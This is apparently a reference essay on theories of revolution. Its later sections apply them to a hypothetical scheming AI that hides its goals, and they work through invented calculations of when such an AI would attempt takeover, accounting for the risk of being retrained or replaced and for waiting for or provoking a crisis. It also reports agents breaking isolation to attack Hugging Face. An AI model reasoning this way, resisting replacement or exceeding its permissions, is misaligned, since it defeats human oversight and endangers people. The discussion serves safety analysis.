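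Nepal's revolt appears to have succeeded without a crisis of the state, since the country had not lost a war, its government was not bankrupt, and its economy was growing. But it was a political revolution at most, because it brought down a government and left the constitution, the courts and the army in place. Its causes also predated the ban. *A year of Gen Z protest* (People's Review, 2026) calls the ban an instant spark and traces the anger to years of unemployment, corruption and nepotism. *We will turn trauma into something beautiful, says Nepal PM Balendra Shah* (Beech, Ghimire and Pradhan) adds that in parts of the south more than half of young people leave to work abroad.

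Those conditions had existed for years without bringing down a government, so they can't explain why one fell that week. The government triggered its own fall by blocking the platforms and then shooting unarmed protesters. As in Egypt in 2011, an attempt to stop people from communicating seems to have brought more of them onto the streets. Activists planned neither mistake, but they had spent weeks giving people a reason to be angry and were ready to call a march when the ban came.

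*Social media and the Arab Spring*, an article from the London School of Economics, argues that online networks work well for the loose coordination needed to remove a ruler but are much less useful for what has to come next. Egypt fits this argument. The young people who filled Tahrir Square had no party that could win an election, and the Muslim Brotherhood, which had been organizing since 1928, won the presidency in 2012. In Bangladesh, student protests drove out the prime minister in 2024, but voters chose an established party over a younger one in February 2026. In Madagascar, young protesters helped drive out the president in October 2025, and a military leader took over.

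Nepal's young protesters did better. On 5 March 2026 the Rastriya Swatantra Party won 182 of the 275 seats in parliament, and Balendra Shah, a 35-year-old rapper, became prime minister. Police arrested Oli the day after Shah took office. But a year after the protests, IANS reported that the economy had hardly changed. Injured protesters and the families of the dead told The Kathmandu Post that the government had not delivered the medical care and jobs it had promised them (*Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal's politics*, 2026). The online poll had helped choose a caretaker, but the party that took power had existed since 2022, and Shah was already mayor of Kathmandu when the protests began.

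## How later theory combines structure, choice and chance

Nepal's prime minister fell because young people had been angry for years, he banned the social media platforms they used, and the army would not fight for him. If any one of these had been missing, he might well have survived. Cases like this have persuaded many scholars that a theory of revolution needs structure, choice and chance, though they disagree about how to combine them.

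### Explaining stability first

Skocpol's generation assumed that governments normally last unless something breaks them. Jack Goldstone's 2001 article, *Toward a Fourth Generation of Revolutionary Theory*, instead asked scholars to "treat stability as problematic" (quoted in Beissinger). A government must keep collecting taxes, paying soldiers and persuading officials that their careers are safe. Goldstone thought scholars should ask how it does this and what happens when it stops.

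He argued that a state is safest when it achieves its own goals, when its elite is united, and when its opponents have no ties to popular protest. A government can usually survive if one of these conditions fails. Saddam Hussein lost a war in 1991 and then faced uprisings across most of Iraq, but his best troops stayed loyal and he ruled for another twelve years.

Several supports rarely fail together by chance. If three supports each failed independently in one year out of ten, all three would fail in the same year about once in a thousand years. Similar reasoning in the 1970s led Goldstone to population growth as a common cause, and later to the PSI. The 2001 article is also consistent with another explanation, that people's actions connect the failures. Disaffected nobles can recruit hungry crowds, and strikers can cut off the money that pays the police.

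Goldstone counted leadership, ideology and networks as causes of revolution in their own right. Revolutionaries recruit through the workplaces, villages and congregations people already belong to, and they borrow familiar stories and symbols. Some also win support by governing the areas they control better than the state does.

The government's reactions matter too. Goldstone thought that reforms work best when a ruler makes them from a position of strength, and that repression works best when it is overwhelming. But rulers can't easily tell how much of either is enough, and many swing between the two, as the shah did in 1978. Whether a structural weakness brings down a government can therefore depend on the ruler's mistakes.

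### Foran's five conditions

Goldstone did not want another list of causes. The American sociologist John Foran thought a list could work if it specified which causes had to coincide. Foran (2005), in *Taking Power*, argues that a social revolution in the Third World succeeds only when five conditions are present together:

- **A. Dependent development.** The economy grows, but on terms that favour richer countries, and growth brings inflation, debt or inequality.
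- **B. An exclusionary state.** A personal dictator or colonial government shuts out the middle class and often the rich as well as the poor.
- **C. Political cultures of opposition.** Different groups share explanations of what is wrong that allow them to act together. Foran includes both Skocpol's ideologies and her cultural idioms here, along with people's own experiences and the organizations they belong to.
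- **D. An economic downturn.**
- **E. A world-systemic opening.** The foreign powers that usually support the government are distracted, divided or unwilling to help.

Foran tested this with Boolean algebra, which treats each condition as either present (a capital letter) or absent (a small letter). If cases described as ABc and Abc both fail, B made no difference to them, and the two reduce to Ac. He scored 39 cases this way, and scored seven of them a second time to explain why the revolutionaries later lost power.

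| Type of case | Examples | Conditions missing |
|---|---|---|
| Successful social and anti-colonial revolutions (10) | Mexico, Cuba, Algeria | None |
| Short-lived revolutions, when they took power (7) | Bolivia in 1952, Grenada in 1979 | None, though a few won elections in open democracies |
| The same revolutions, when they lost power | Chile in 1973, Grenada in 1983 | C and E |
| Failed attempts (8) | El Salvador, Peru, China in 1989 | B, C and E |
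| Political revolutions only (5) | The Philippines, South Africa | C and E, and either A or D |
| No attempt (9) | Egypt, South Korea, Brazil | C and E, often with others |

Every case of failure lacked both an effective political culture and a favourable international situation. This looks like strong support for the theory, but by this scoring the two conditions were always present or absent together. The cases therefore can't show whether a persuasive opposition can win without a favourable international situation.

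Foran also scored the countries less strictly, and a few then lacked only one condition. Egypt, for example, lacked only the opening, and Cuba under Castro lacked only the culture of opposition. These cases are better evidence that both conditions matter, but the result depends on how strictly he scored.

Many of the failed revolutions Foran studied had partial scores, which he counted as present when explaining why rebels had made an attempt and as absent when explaining why they had lost. He is open about this, and the method has some logic, since an opposition can be strong enough to start a revolt and too divided to win it. But this scoring makes it much harder for any failure to count against his theory.

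The theory's one falsifiable claim is that no revolution succeeds without all five conditions. Chile was a problem for this claim because it had no dictator when it elected the socialist Salvador Allende in 1970. Foran responded by widening the second condition to include genuinely open democracies, where radicals can win office by voting. He could instead have decided that an election victory is not a revolution.

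Scholars also dispute some of the scores. Foran treats Jimmy Carter's human-rights policy as an opening in Iran, but Kurzman found that Carter kept supporting the shah. Revolutionaries can produce some of the conditions themselves. Foran notes that Castro's movement helped cause Cuba's downturn by disrupting the 1958 sugar harvest.

### What starts an urban uprising and what wins it

Mark Beissinger doubts that any single list can cover every revolution, because people have made revolutions for such different purposes. His book *The Revolutionary City* (2022) draws on a dataset of 345 revolutionary episodes since 1900. In *Mark R. Beissinger* (Laczó, 2022), an interview about the book, he says that three-quarters of the revolutionary episodes in cities were armed before 1985, while three-quarters have been unarmed since then.

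The most common kind of revolution today is what he calls the urban civic revolution, in which people try to remove an abusive government by filling the centre of a large city with as many protesters as possible. He finds that these revolutions tend to begin in lower-middle and middle-income countries with little oil and a corrupt, repressive government whose leader has long been in power. According to International Policy Digest, they do not follow the poverty and inequality associated with social revolutions.

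State weakness doesn't predict urban revolutions. Beissinger's *Location and Rebellion* compares 165 countries between 1900 and 2014. Rural revolutions usually broke out where the state was weak, with fewer soldiers per person, lower fiscal capacity and less control of its territory. Countries with urban revolutions had states of about average strength or better, and more soldiers per person than most. Skocpol had endorsed the saying that weakness, rather than oppression, breeds revolution, but Beissinger concludes that the reverse is true in cities.

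Temporary opportunities mattered much more in cities than in the countryside. He looked at political reforms, elections under authoritarian rule, revolutions abroad, foreign wars and financial crises. Almost three-quarters of urban episodes began during at least one of these, compared with 44 percent of rural ones. After accounting for other differences between countries, he found that any one of them more than quadrupled the risk of an urban uprising. The risk is still low in most years. A fourfold increase would raise a 1 percent chance of an uprising to 4 percent.

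Almost half of the urban episodes were part of a wave of revolutions that began in another country, so foreign revolutionaries had helped create the opportunity for them.

Whether a revolution succeeds depends partly on where protesters gather and how many come. Protesters near parliament and the ministries can disrupt the government far more than guerrillas in distant hills, but the police can also reach them easily. Beissinger calls this the repression–disruption trade-off. A very large crowd makes the trade-off more favorable to protesters, because a government that shoots may bring even more people into the streets of its own capital. To attract such crowds, organizers accept anyone who wants the ruler gone. The resulting coalitions often quarrel in office, and Beissinger finds that corruption afterwards is about as bad as before.

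The conditions that make an uprising likely are mostly features of the regime and its circumstances at the time, while the result depends more on how many people protest, where they gather and how the government responds. This supports a limited version of each theory, but structure also affects the result. Protesters can fill squares with hundreds of thousands of people only in a large city, and Beissinger argues that even the mistakes governments make under pressure have structural causes. His tests of state strength concern how uprisings begin, so a weak state may still help protesters win, as Way's evidence about unpaid police suggests.

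In *What's New in Revolutions?*, a mostly admiring review, Sidney Tarrow questions the division of revolutions into urban and rural types. He points out that the Russian revolution of 1905 grew out of a peaceful demonstration in the capital, and that Tunisia's uprising began with economic demands in the provinces. If many revolutions are mixtures, some of the contrast between the types depends on how a researcher sorts them. But Beissinger sorted his cases in several ways, and the main difference in state strength remained.

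He compares urban revolutions to hurricanes, which form over particular oceans in particular seasons, though most disturbances that could become hurricanes die out. This fits governments that can still save themselves better than Goldstone's comparison to an earthquake does. But it doesn't show what is uncertain about an uprising, or whether knowing more would remove the uncertainty.

### When nobody has decided yet

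In *The Structure of Contingency* (2015), the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff gives contingency a narrower meaning than bad luck. He focuses on moments when the outcome for a whole group is indeterminate because each member is waiting to see what the others will do. He calls this mutual uncertainty. The members' earlier interests and beliefs do not settle the result, because nobody has yet decided how to act on them.

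Suppose nine officers must decide whether to obey an order to shoot, and each wants above all to do what the other eight do. If they all obeyed or all refused, none of them would have a reason to change his mind, and their preferences favour neither outcome. The first to speak may decide which happens, and he may speak first only because somebody looked at him.

Ermakoff's moments differ from those in Kuran's theory, where people have thresholds but hide them. Anyone who knew all ten thresholds in Kuran's example could work out how many people would protest, so the outcome is surprising because we don't know the thresholds. In Ermakoff's moments, even perfect knowledge of each person's opinions an hour earlier would not be enough to predict what they would do. These moments also differ from accidents such as the shah's cancer, which came from outside the political struggle.

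Ermakoff's main case is the night of 4 August 1789, when the French deputies gave up their privileges. He reconstructs the session action by action, asking which steps depended on earlier ones. Sewell had attributed the outcome to the deputies' ideas about privilege. Mutual uncertainty can explain why a few early speeches had so much influence, since the deputies did not know how far their colleagues would go and were looking for a sign.

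Ermakoff had studied the same problem in an earlier book, *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), about two parliaments that gave away their own power. In March 1933 the German Reichstag voted 444 to 94 to let Adolf Hitler's government make laws without it. In July 1940 French legislators voted 569 to 80 to give Marshal Pétain power to write a new constitution. Fear of the new rulers and sympathy for them clearly influenced many votes, but Ermakoff thinks these motives do not fully explain the results. In Germany, several deputies of the Catholic Centre Party opposed the law in a private meeting and then voted for it with the rest of their party.

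He also separates the size of a person's influence from the openness of the outcome. One person can have great influence in four ways:

- by giving orders from the top of a hierarchy;
- by tipping an even balance between two sides;
- by starting a chain of reactions;
- by changing what members of a group believe about one another.

King Juan Carlos did the first and the last when he opposed the Spanish coup on television in 1981. But a person can do any of these things predictably, and the outcome is contingent in Ermakoff's sense only if the group was undecided.

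On this account, structure and chance can both help explain a revolution. Debt and peasant revolt brought the French deputies to their session, and would have done so whoever spoke first. Historians can look for evidence of mutual uncertainty, such as hesitation, private efforts to learn others' views, and sudden unanimity. But this evidence is often poor, because people who wavered have good reasons to claim later that they had always been sure or had no choice.

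### Causes that change one another

George Lawson, whose criticism of Skocpol appeared earlier, thinks lists like Foran's misrepresent how causes work. In *Anatomies of Revolution* (2019), he argues for a relational approach, in which a condition's effect depends on the other conditions, the order of events and what the people involved are doing to each other. Killing protesters brought more Nicaraguans into the opposition in 1978 but cleared the streets in Iran in January 2026, so a list that just includes "repression" cannot explain both outcomes.

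Lawson applies the same reasoning to foreign influence. Trade, empire and borrowed ideas have already shaped a country's government and its opposition, so he does not treat foreign influence as pressure added from outside. Because the shah's army was partly an American creation, for example, American doubts affected it from within.

This approach describes many cases well, but it makes prediction difficult. Progress in Political Economy finds Lawson's treatment of causation the trickier part of his book. If every cause depends on all the others, a scholar can explain any outcome by describing how the causes happened to combine. Lawson can answer that some combinations recur, as the alliance of guerrillas and businessmen against a personal dictator did in Cuba and Nicaragua. But once he specifies which combinations recur, his theory comes close to Foran's again.

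### Does the combination explain anything?

Goldstone had hoped that a fourth generation would unify the field. More than a decade later, Beck wrote in *Revolutions* that it had not, and that theories of causes and mechanisms had multiplied instead. In 2019 Jamie Allinson argued that a fifth generation had already arrived and failed, while Benjamin Abrams thought its supposed members still belonged to the fourth. Beck and Ritter, whose own work was part of the dispute, replied that both sides had started from false premises. In *On Revolutions* (2022), Beck, Ritter, Lawson and three other scholars argued that familiar pairs such as structure and agency, or violence and non-violence, make revolutions harder to understand.

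Renaming the generations doesn't answer two more serious criticisms. The first is that these theories list causes without ranking them by importance. This is less damaging to Foran than it looks, because if all five conditions are necessary, none can be more necessary than the others. But it is a fair criticism of anyone who claims that each condition only improves the odds, because they also need to say by how much, as Beissinger does for the temporary opportunities.

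The second criticism is that the combined theories cannot be proved wrong, since anyone can say after a government falls that its supports had failed. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the conditions before they know the result. Goldstone and Sadjadpour came close to doing so in their forecast for Iran, but they did not say how much disloyalty in the security forces would be enough.

Recent statistical work answers the first criticism better. Medvedev and Korotayev, using machine learning, and Beissinger both find that unarmed uprisings are more likely to begin in countries with a long-serving leader, a middling level of development and little oil income. Because they used different methods, their agreement is a good reason to trust these findings.

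These results are much less informative about who wins, because they come from yearly data on whole countries. Such data don't show whether the opposition had a capable leader or whether a group of officers was waiting for someone to speak first.

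## How long would a power-seeking AI wait before acting?

Someone who hates a dictator may hide it for years and join a protest only once the crowd is large enough. Some AI researchers worry that an AI system could behave similarly, which they call scheming. Suppose training gave an AI a goal that its makers did not intend. If it pursued that goal openly while it was weak, they would notice and retrain it, so it might do what they asked until it was strong enough to take control.

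A structural theorist might advise a revolutionary to wait until the state weakens. A scheming AI could gain by waiting even if governments did not weaken, because its developers would keep making it more capable. This suggests that a power-seeking AI would be patient and that its first attempt would probably succeed.

### Why waiting could cost the AI its chance

*Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a power-seeking AI might not have much time. More training could change its goal, even if no one had noticed that goal. Its developers could also abandon it for a better model or because the company's plans had changed. Either event would be a disaster by the standards of the original goal, because no system would be left to pursue it.

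An AI can't assume that its successor will share its goals. Human movements rarely face this problem. English Puritans were able to wait about eighty years for the crown to break down because each generation taught its beliefs to the next.

According to the essay, the first takeover attempt might therefore come from a weaker system than people usually imagine. That system might still be worse than humans at many mental tasks and make the same strange mistakes as today's models. People would have a better chance of stopping it, but they would then have to prevent a second, better attempt.

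The argument depends on how easily training changes an AI's goal, which nobody knows. A scheming AI already does well in training whatever its goal is, so training might put no pressure on the goal to change. According to the essay, though, training would put no pressure on the goal to stay the same either, and could change it by accident. A capable enough AI might learn to protect its goal, but it would still have reason to hurry unless it learned this before it could attempt a takeover.

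The AI might also accept a small change to its goal in return for becoming more capable. Each later change would look minor too, but together they could leave it with a very different goal.

Replacement risk is the chance, over a given period, that developers retrain, withdraw or supersede an AI before it acts. The essay's guess is that retraining accounts for most of this risk, and that cancelled projects or a crash in the industry add less. But an AI could do little about cancellations or a crash, so they would put some pressure on it to act even if it could protect its goal perfectly from retraining.

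### A worked example

The essay suggests that an AI would weigh the rate at which it expects its goal to decay against the rate at which its odds improve. The following example is this reference's own and uses invented numbers. Suppose a takeover attempt has a 5 percent chance of success now, 15 percent in a year and 25 percent in two years. To find the AI's overall chance, we multiply the chance of success by the chance that the AI is still there to try:

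overall chance = chance of success after *t* years × (1 − yearly replacement risk)^*t*

| When the AI acts | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Overall chance if the yearly replacement risk is 20% | Overall chance if it is 50% | Overall chance if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 5% | 5% | **5%** |
| In one year | 15% | 12% | **7.5%** | 3% |
| In two years | 25% | **16%** | 6.25% | 1% |

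The AI does best by waiting one year if the risk is 50 percent, and by acting at once if the risk is 80 percent, although it will then fail 19 times out of 20.

The best time to act depends on how fast the AI's chance of success grows relative to its current level. That chance triples in the first year, from 5 to 15 percent, so waiting is worthwhile if the AI has more than a one-in-three chance of avoiding replacement that year. In the second year the chance of success grows only from 15 to 25 percent, so the AI needs more than a 60 percent chance of avoiding replacement to justify waiting again. It should wait two years if the yearly risk of replacement is below 40 percent, one year if the risk is between 40 and about 67 percent, and not at all if the risk is higher. A crisis that briefly raised the chance of success would also change the best date.

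In this example, developers who replaced their models more often would face more takeover attempts but fewer successful ones. At a 50 percent risk of replacement, developers replace the AI half the time before it does anything. It tries and fails in 42.5 percent of cases and succeeds in 7.5 percent. At an 80 percent risk, it always tries but succeeds in only 5 percent of cases.

The question of when an AI would act is interesting only because it might fail. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that weighs a confrontation with humans against the risk that they shut it down, but assumes for simplicity that a confrontation always succeeds, so the AI gains nothing by waiting for better odds.

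Other systems' actions might also improve an AI's odds. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes a hypothetical model at a second-tier company that foresees a general AI uprising within a few years. The model might never be able to win alone, but it could behave well in training to survive until the uprising and join it.

### What failure costs and what peace offers

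The example counts a successful takeover and nothing else. Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) that a rational AI would compare its favourite takeover plan with its best peaceful option, and that five things affect the choice:

- how good the peaceful option is for the AI;
- how much it values the world it would control after winning;
- how much it objects to what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing;
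- how likely it thinks the plan is to succeed;
- how bad a failed attempt would be for it.

In a later essay, Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company with a 50 percent chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on the money, but also on how much she likes her job, how she feels about stealing and living in hiding, and how much she fears prison.

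Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover could ignore most of this because they assumed an AI so powerful that it would win easily and in many different ways. If it objected to one method, it could use another. Once success is uncertain, however, an AI with a modest goal has good reason to leave the world alone. In one classic example, an AI takes over the world to make sure it has made a single paperclip. Carlsmith points out that even a 1 percent chance of losing the paperclip in the attempt would make this plan look much worse.

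Suppose that, in the invented example, a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed attempt −10, and peaceful cooperation 10, which the AI gets even if its developers later replace it. An attempt then beats cooperation only if its chance of success is above about 18 percent. Acting now is worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −4.5, and acting in a year is worth 6.5, so cooperation is better than either. Acting in two years is worth 17.5. The AI would therefore wait two years even at a 50 percent replacement risk, whereas one year was the best choice at that risk before we added these payoffs. If cooperation were worth 20, the AI would need a chance of success above 27 percent and would not act at any of these times.

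The result assumes that a replaced AI still gets something for having cooperated. If replacement were as bad for it as a failed takeover, it would have nothing to lose by trying, and the first table would apply again. Whether an AI has a peaceful option therefore depends partly on what its developers offer. *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that developers offer something to misaligned AIs that are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over, since these may have no other good options. AIs strong enough to win would probably refuse, according to the paper. Governments facing revolt have made similar concessions, as Britain's did when it widened the vote in 1832.

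An AI would also mind replacement less if it expected the next model to share its goals. *Making deals with early schemers* treats this as possible but hard to estimate the likelihood of, and as very unlikely if the AI wants things for itself. It is also doubtful that a scheming AI could deliberately pass on its goals, since its developer had failed to give it the goals the company intended.

Readers of Carlsmith's 2024 essay disagreed about how much any peaceful option would be worth to a power-seeking AI. One thought it would be worth close to nothing, because the AI's values would hardly overlap with ours, and expected such an AI to pick plans that looked harmless while slowly improving its position. Another argued that war is wasteful and risky even for the strong, and that an AI could sell its work and buy most of what it wanted. This second argument is stronger while several powerful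 AIs and governments can resist a takeover than if one system is far ahead of everyone else. Neither reader had evidence about what an actual AI would value.

### Influence without a takeover

An AI might also spread its values gradually. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (2024), Katja Grace points out that human tastes and customs change constantly, and that someone with unusual values can write about them, make videos or invent a symbol that catches on. An AI that talks to billions of people has a much larger audience than most writers. Grace thinks that anyone too weak to take over the world would usually do better this way than by staying silent and hoping to become all-powerful later.

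She also doubts that total control is worth disproportionately more than partial control. Controlling 1 percent of the world might give an AI about 1 percent of the future on average. In the first table, the best overall chance of success at a 50 percent replacement risk was 7.5 percent, so an AI that could win lasting influence over 8 percent of the world would do better to accept that share.

If Grace is right, people should see more AIs openly promoting odd values and fewer lying in wait. She does not find this entirely reassuring, since AIs could change what people care about long before any of them could seize power.

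But developers would probably retrain an AI that kept promoting values they disliked, so an AI that promotes its values openly risks being replaced too. Retraining might also teach the AI to persuade people less noticeably. Grace's argument works best where developers don't notice the influence or don't mind it.

### Would early systems reason this way?

All of these calculations assume an AI that estimates its odds reasonably well and acts on them. Some readers of the Forum essay doubted that early systems would. One expected some systems to try to break out too early and others to wait too long. Another reader thought that any system with more than about a 5 percent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be fairly rational. The first reader replied that a system could understand the world well but still reason poorly about its own values and future versions of itself, because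 training might never have tested that kind of reasoning.

This objection weakens the prediction about timing more than the prediction that weak attempts will occur. Overconfident systems would also act too soon, so early failures could happen even if replacement risk were low. However, the Forum essay raises the possibility that nothing would lead an AI to consider a takeover until some time after it became able to attempt one, and by then it could be much more capable.

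An AI also has reason to wait only if its goal extends far enough into the future. Carlsmith notes that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task has little use for power that takes longer than that to acquire. Companies want AIs that can plan over months or years for jobs such as helping a business grow, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about what happens indefinitely far into the future.

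The unauthorized actions of AI agents in 2026 seem to have come from short-term goals. In July, during a security test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate began communicating, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, helped investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Greenblatt adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

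These agents were trying to pass a test within days, so their haste is weak evidence about how long an AI with a long-term goal would wait. Their actions do show that systems can take drastic unauthorized action without any plan to gain power. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they were "really not trying very hard to be sneaky or play the long game", but thinks they could easily have hidden more if they had been trying to fool human investigators. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some agents also sacrificed their own results to help the group. An AI that cared about a group in this way might mind being replaced less, and so wait longer.

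The investigation covered about a week of activity and relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators could not be sure that this model was honest with them. Incidents are also a biased sample, as famous revolutions are, because an AI that acts too early leaves evidence, while one that is waiting successfully looks the same as an AI with nothing to hide.

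## Would a power-seeking AI wait for a crisis or cause one?

In the last section's worked example, the AI's chance of success rose each year because its developers kept improving it. A crisis could also make the chance jump, because a government that is fighting a war or trying to restore a failed power grid has less time to check what its AI systems are doing.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that an AI disaster would probably come during a crisis. He imagines businesses and governments handing more and more work to AI systems, some of which try to gain influence. At first these systems look harmless and make themselves useful, because that gets them more work. Eventually society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together.

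Christiano expects the final failure in "some period of heightened vulnerability", such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He reasons that recovery would first become impossible during such a crisis, and that the shock could set off a chain of failures. A few automated systems would misbehave, making the crisis worse and pushing other systems into conditions unlike those in their training. Frightened people would make mistakes too.

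His first reason holds even if no AI is waiting for a crisis. Suppose a society's ability to recover starts at 100 and falls by 5 a year as it relies more on AI. A crisis temporarily lowers it by another 30, and below 40 the society cannot recover. Without a crisis it would reach 40 after twelve years, but a crisis at any time after the sixth year would push it below 40. If serious crises come about once in ten years, the chance of at least one between the sixth and twelfth years is about 45 percent. If dependence grew half as fast, the dangerous period would last twelve years and the chance would be about 70 percent. So Christiano's "probably" is more convincing if society comes to depend on AI slowly. He says that very fast progress would bring his expectations closer to the familiar story of one powerful system that surprises its makers.

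### Slow damage and sudden triggers

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a similar process that involves no power-seeking AI. In this process, which she calls accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken a society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts it with decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a catastrophe abruptly.

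Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked media have made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without lasting harm to humanity as a whole. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a wider collapse but a weaker reason to expect a permanent one, since the world recovered from the pandemic.

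Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, used to expect something like Christiano's story. His *Catastrophe through Chaos* (January 2025) describes a messier one. He imagines that over six months to three years, AI goes from transforming the economy to far exceeding human abilities, while at least three companies compete closely. The risks of war between states, misuse by a malicious group, a seizure of power by one company or one country, and an AI that nobody controls all grow at once. He compares the mood to the Cold War combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War. This is his middle guess about how a catastrophe would happen, and he also thinks AI development could go very well.

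Hobbhahn says it is very hard to predict which danger would materialize first. Goldstone said much the same about what triggers a revolution, but he had an index he could calculate. Nobody has measured how close a society is to being unable to recover from an AI failure. Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring and simulations that could find that point. Until someone does this, people can explain any collapse afterward by saying that resilience must have been low, just as they can explain the fall of any government by saying that it must have been weak.

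*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) goes further than any of these accounts, treating it as highly improbable that a society could remain vulnerable to losing control of AI without something eventually triggering the loss. That may be true given unlimited time, but states have often been vulnerable for a while and then recovered, as Britain did after 1832, so the outcome depends heavily on how long the vulnerability lasts.

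### Three options and their odds

A power-seeking AI could act at once, wait for a crisis or try to cause one. The comparison below is original to this reference, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a takeover attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time in normal conditions and 20 percent of the time in a crisis. Crises arrive at a rate of *m* a year. Developers replace the AI at a rate of *r* a year, which gives it a reason to hurry (see *Can the AI afford to wait?*). For simplicity, assume the AI doesn't become more capable while it waits.

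If *m* is 0.1 and *r* is 1, a century would bring about 10 crises and 100 replacements. The first of these events to happen would therefore be a crisis about 10 times in 110, or 9 percent of the time. In general:

value of waiting = *m* ÷ (*m* + *r*) × 20%

If an attempt to cause a crisis works with probability *q*, the attempt is worth *q* × 20%. Both formulas include the 20%, so causing a crisis is better than waiting only if *q* is greater than *m* ÷ (*m* + *r*).

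| | Developers replace the AI about once a year (*r* = 1) | About once every four years (*r* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2% | 2% |
| Wait for a crisis | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Cause a crisis, if that works one time in five | 4% | 4% |
| How often causing a crisis must work to beat waiting | 9% | 29% |

An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has little reason to wait for a crisis, because one will probably come too late. It would rather try to cause one than wait or act at once, even if the attempt worked only slightly more than 10 percent of the time. An AI that expects to last four years would need much better odds to make the same choice.

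The table counts only successes. If developers replace the AI at a rate of once a year, acting at once and waiting succeed almost equally often, but an AI that acts at once fails 98 times out of 100. One that waits fails about 7 times, and about 91 times its developers replace it before any crisis comes. An AI that considered a failed attempt worse than being replaced would wait.

The comparison also assumes that a failed provocation exposes the AI and ends its chances. If half of such failures went unnoticed and the AI could go back to waiting, the required success rates would fall from 9 and 29 percent to about 5 and 17 percent. The choice between waiting and provoking a crisis would therefore depend a good deal on how well people investigate accidents and attacks.

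The least certain number is how much a crisis would improve the AI's chance of success. Beissinger found that temporary opportunities more than quadrupled the risk of an urban uprising, but that figure is about whether uprisings start, not who wins. If a crisis raised the AI's chance fourfold, from 2 to 8 percent, waiting would give the AI with one year only a 0.7 percent chance. The AI with four years would have a 2.3 percent chance, barely better than the 2 percent it would have by acting at once.

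### What history says about causing a crisis

Small groups have rarely created openings. In nine of Wickham-Crowley's eleven cases, Latin American guerrillas fought governments sturdier than a personal dictatorship, and they lost all nine. Nine straight losses would be unlikely if such attempts worked 29 percent of the time, but would happen about two times in five if they worked 9 percent of the time. So the record suggests that a patient AI would do better to wait for a crisis, but it can't rule out that an AI with little time would do better to provoke one.

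A group that causes a crisis may not benefit from it, as Uruguay's guerrillas found. The calculation treats a crisis the AI caused as equal to one that happened on its own. This overstates the value of causing one, because a government that suspects an attack will look for the attacker. If a provoked crisis raised the AI's chance to only 10 percent, attempts to provoke one would have to succeed twice as often to be worthwhile: 18 percent of the time for the AI with one year and 57 percent for the AI with four.

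The Iranian movement of 1978 is better evidence that people can break a state deliberately, but it took about a year of protest and millions of marchers. American and Israeli bombs killed the supreme leader of the regime that followed in 2026, and the regime quickly replaced him, so even great force may not be enough to break a state.

### Does AI persuasion change the odds?

Guevara's band could talk to people in a few villages, but an AI could talk to millions of people at once. If the AI was also unusually persuasive, we might underestimate what it could do by judging from past revolutions.

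Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. They published their plans for each experiment before collecting data. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary volunteers, winners of an online persuasion contest, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

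In the first three experiments, each conversation concerned one of ten British policy proposals, and people rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after. The AI systems moved people's views by about 14 points in the first two experiments. The debaters, who prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses, moved them by about 6 points less. Coaching reduced the gap to about 4 points. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved views by about 7 points, and the AI moved them by 6 points more.

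The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. When the researchers limited an AI to the coached debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a group that had discussed something unrelated, people who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

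These effects had faded when the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026. Five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on respondents from the first three experiments had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People from the charity experiment received a new bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

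*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk with an AI about one of eight real petitions. In two experiments, people the AI tried to persuade were 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked to an AI about something neutral. Giving people information about the issue was the most effective method for changing their opinions but the least effective for getting them to sign.

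The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause and the behaviour of people who already supported it. This fits the evidence from Africa, where phones increased protest only during economic downturns.

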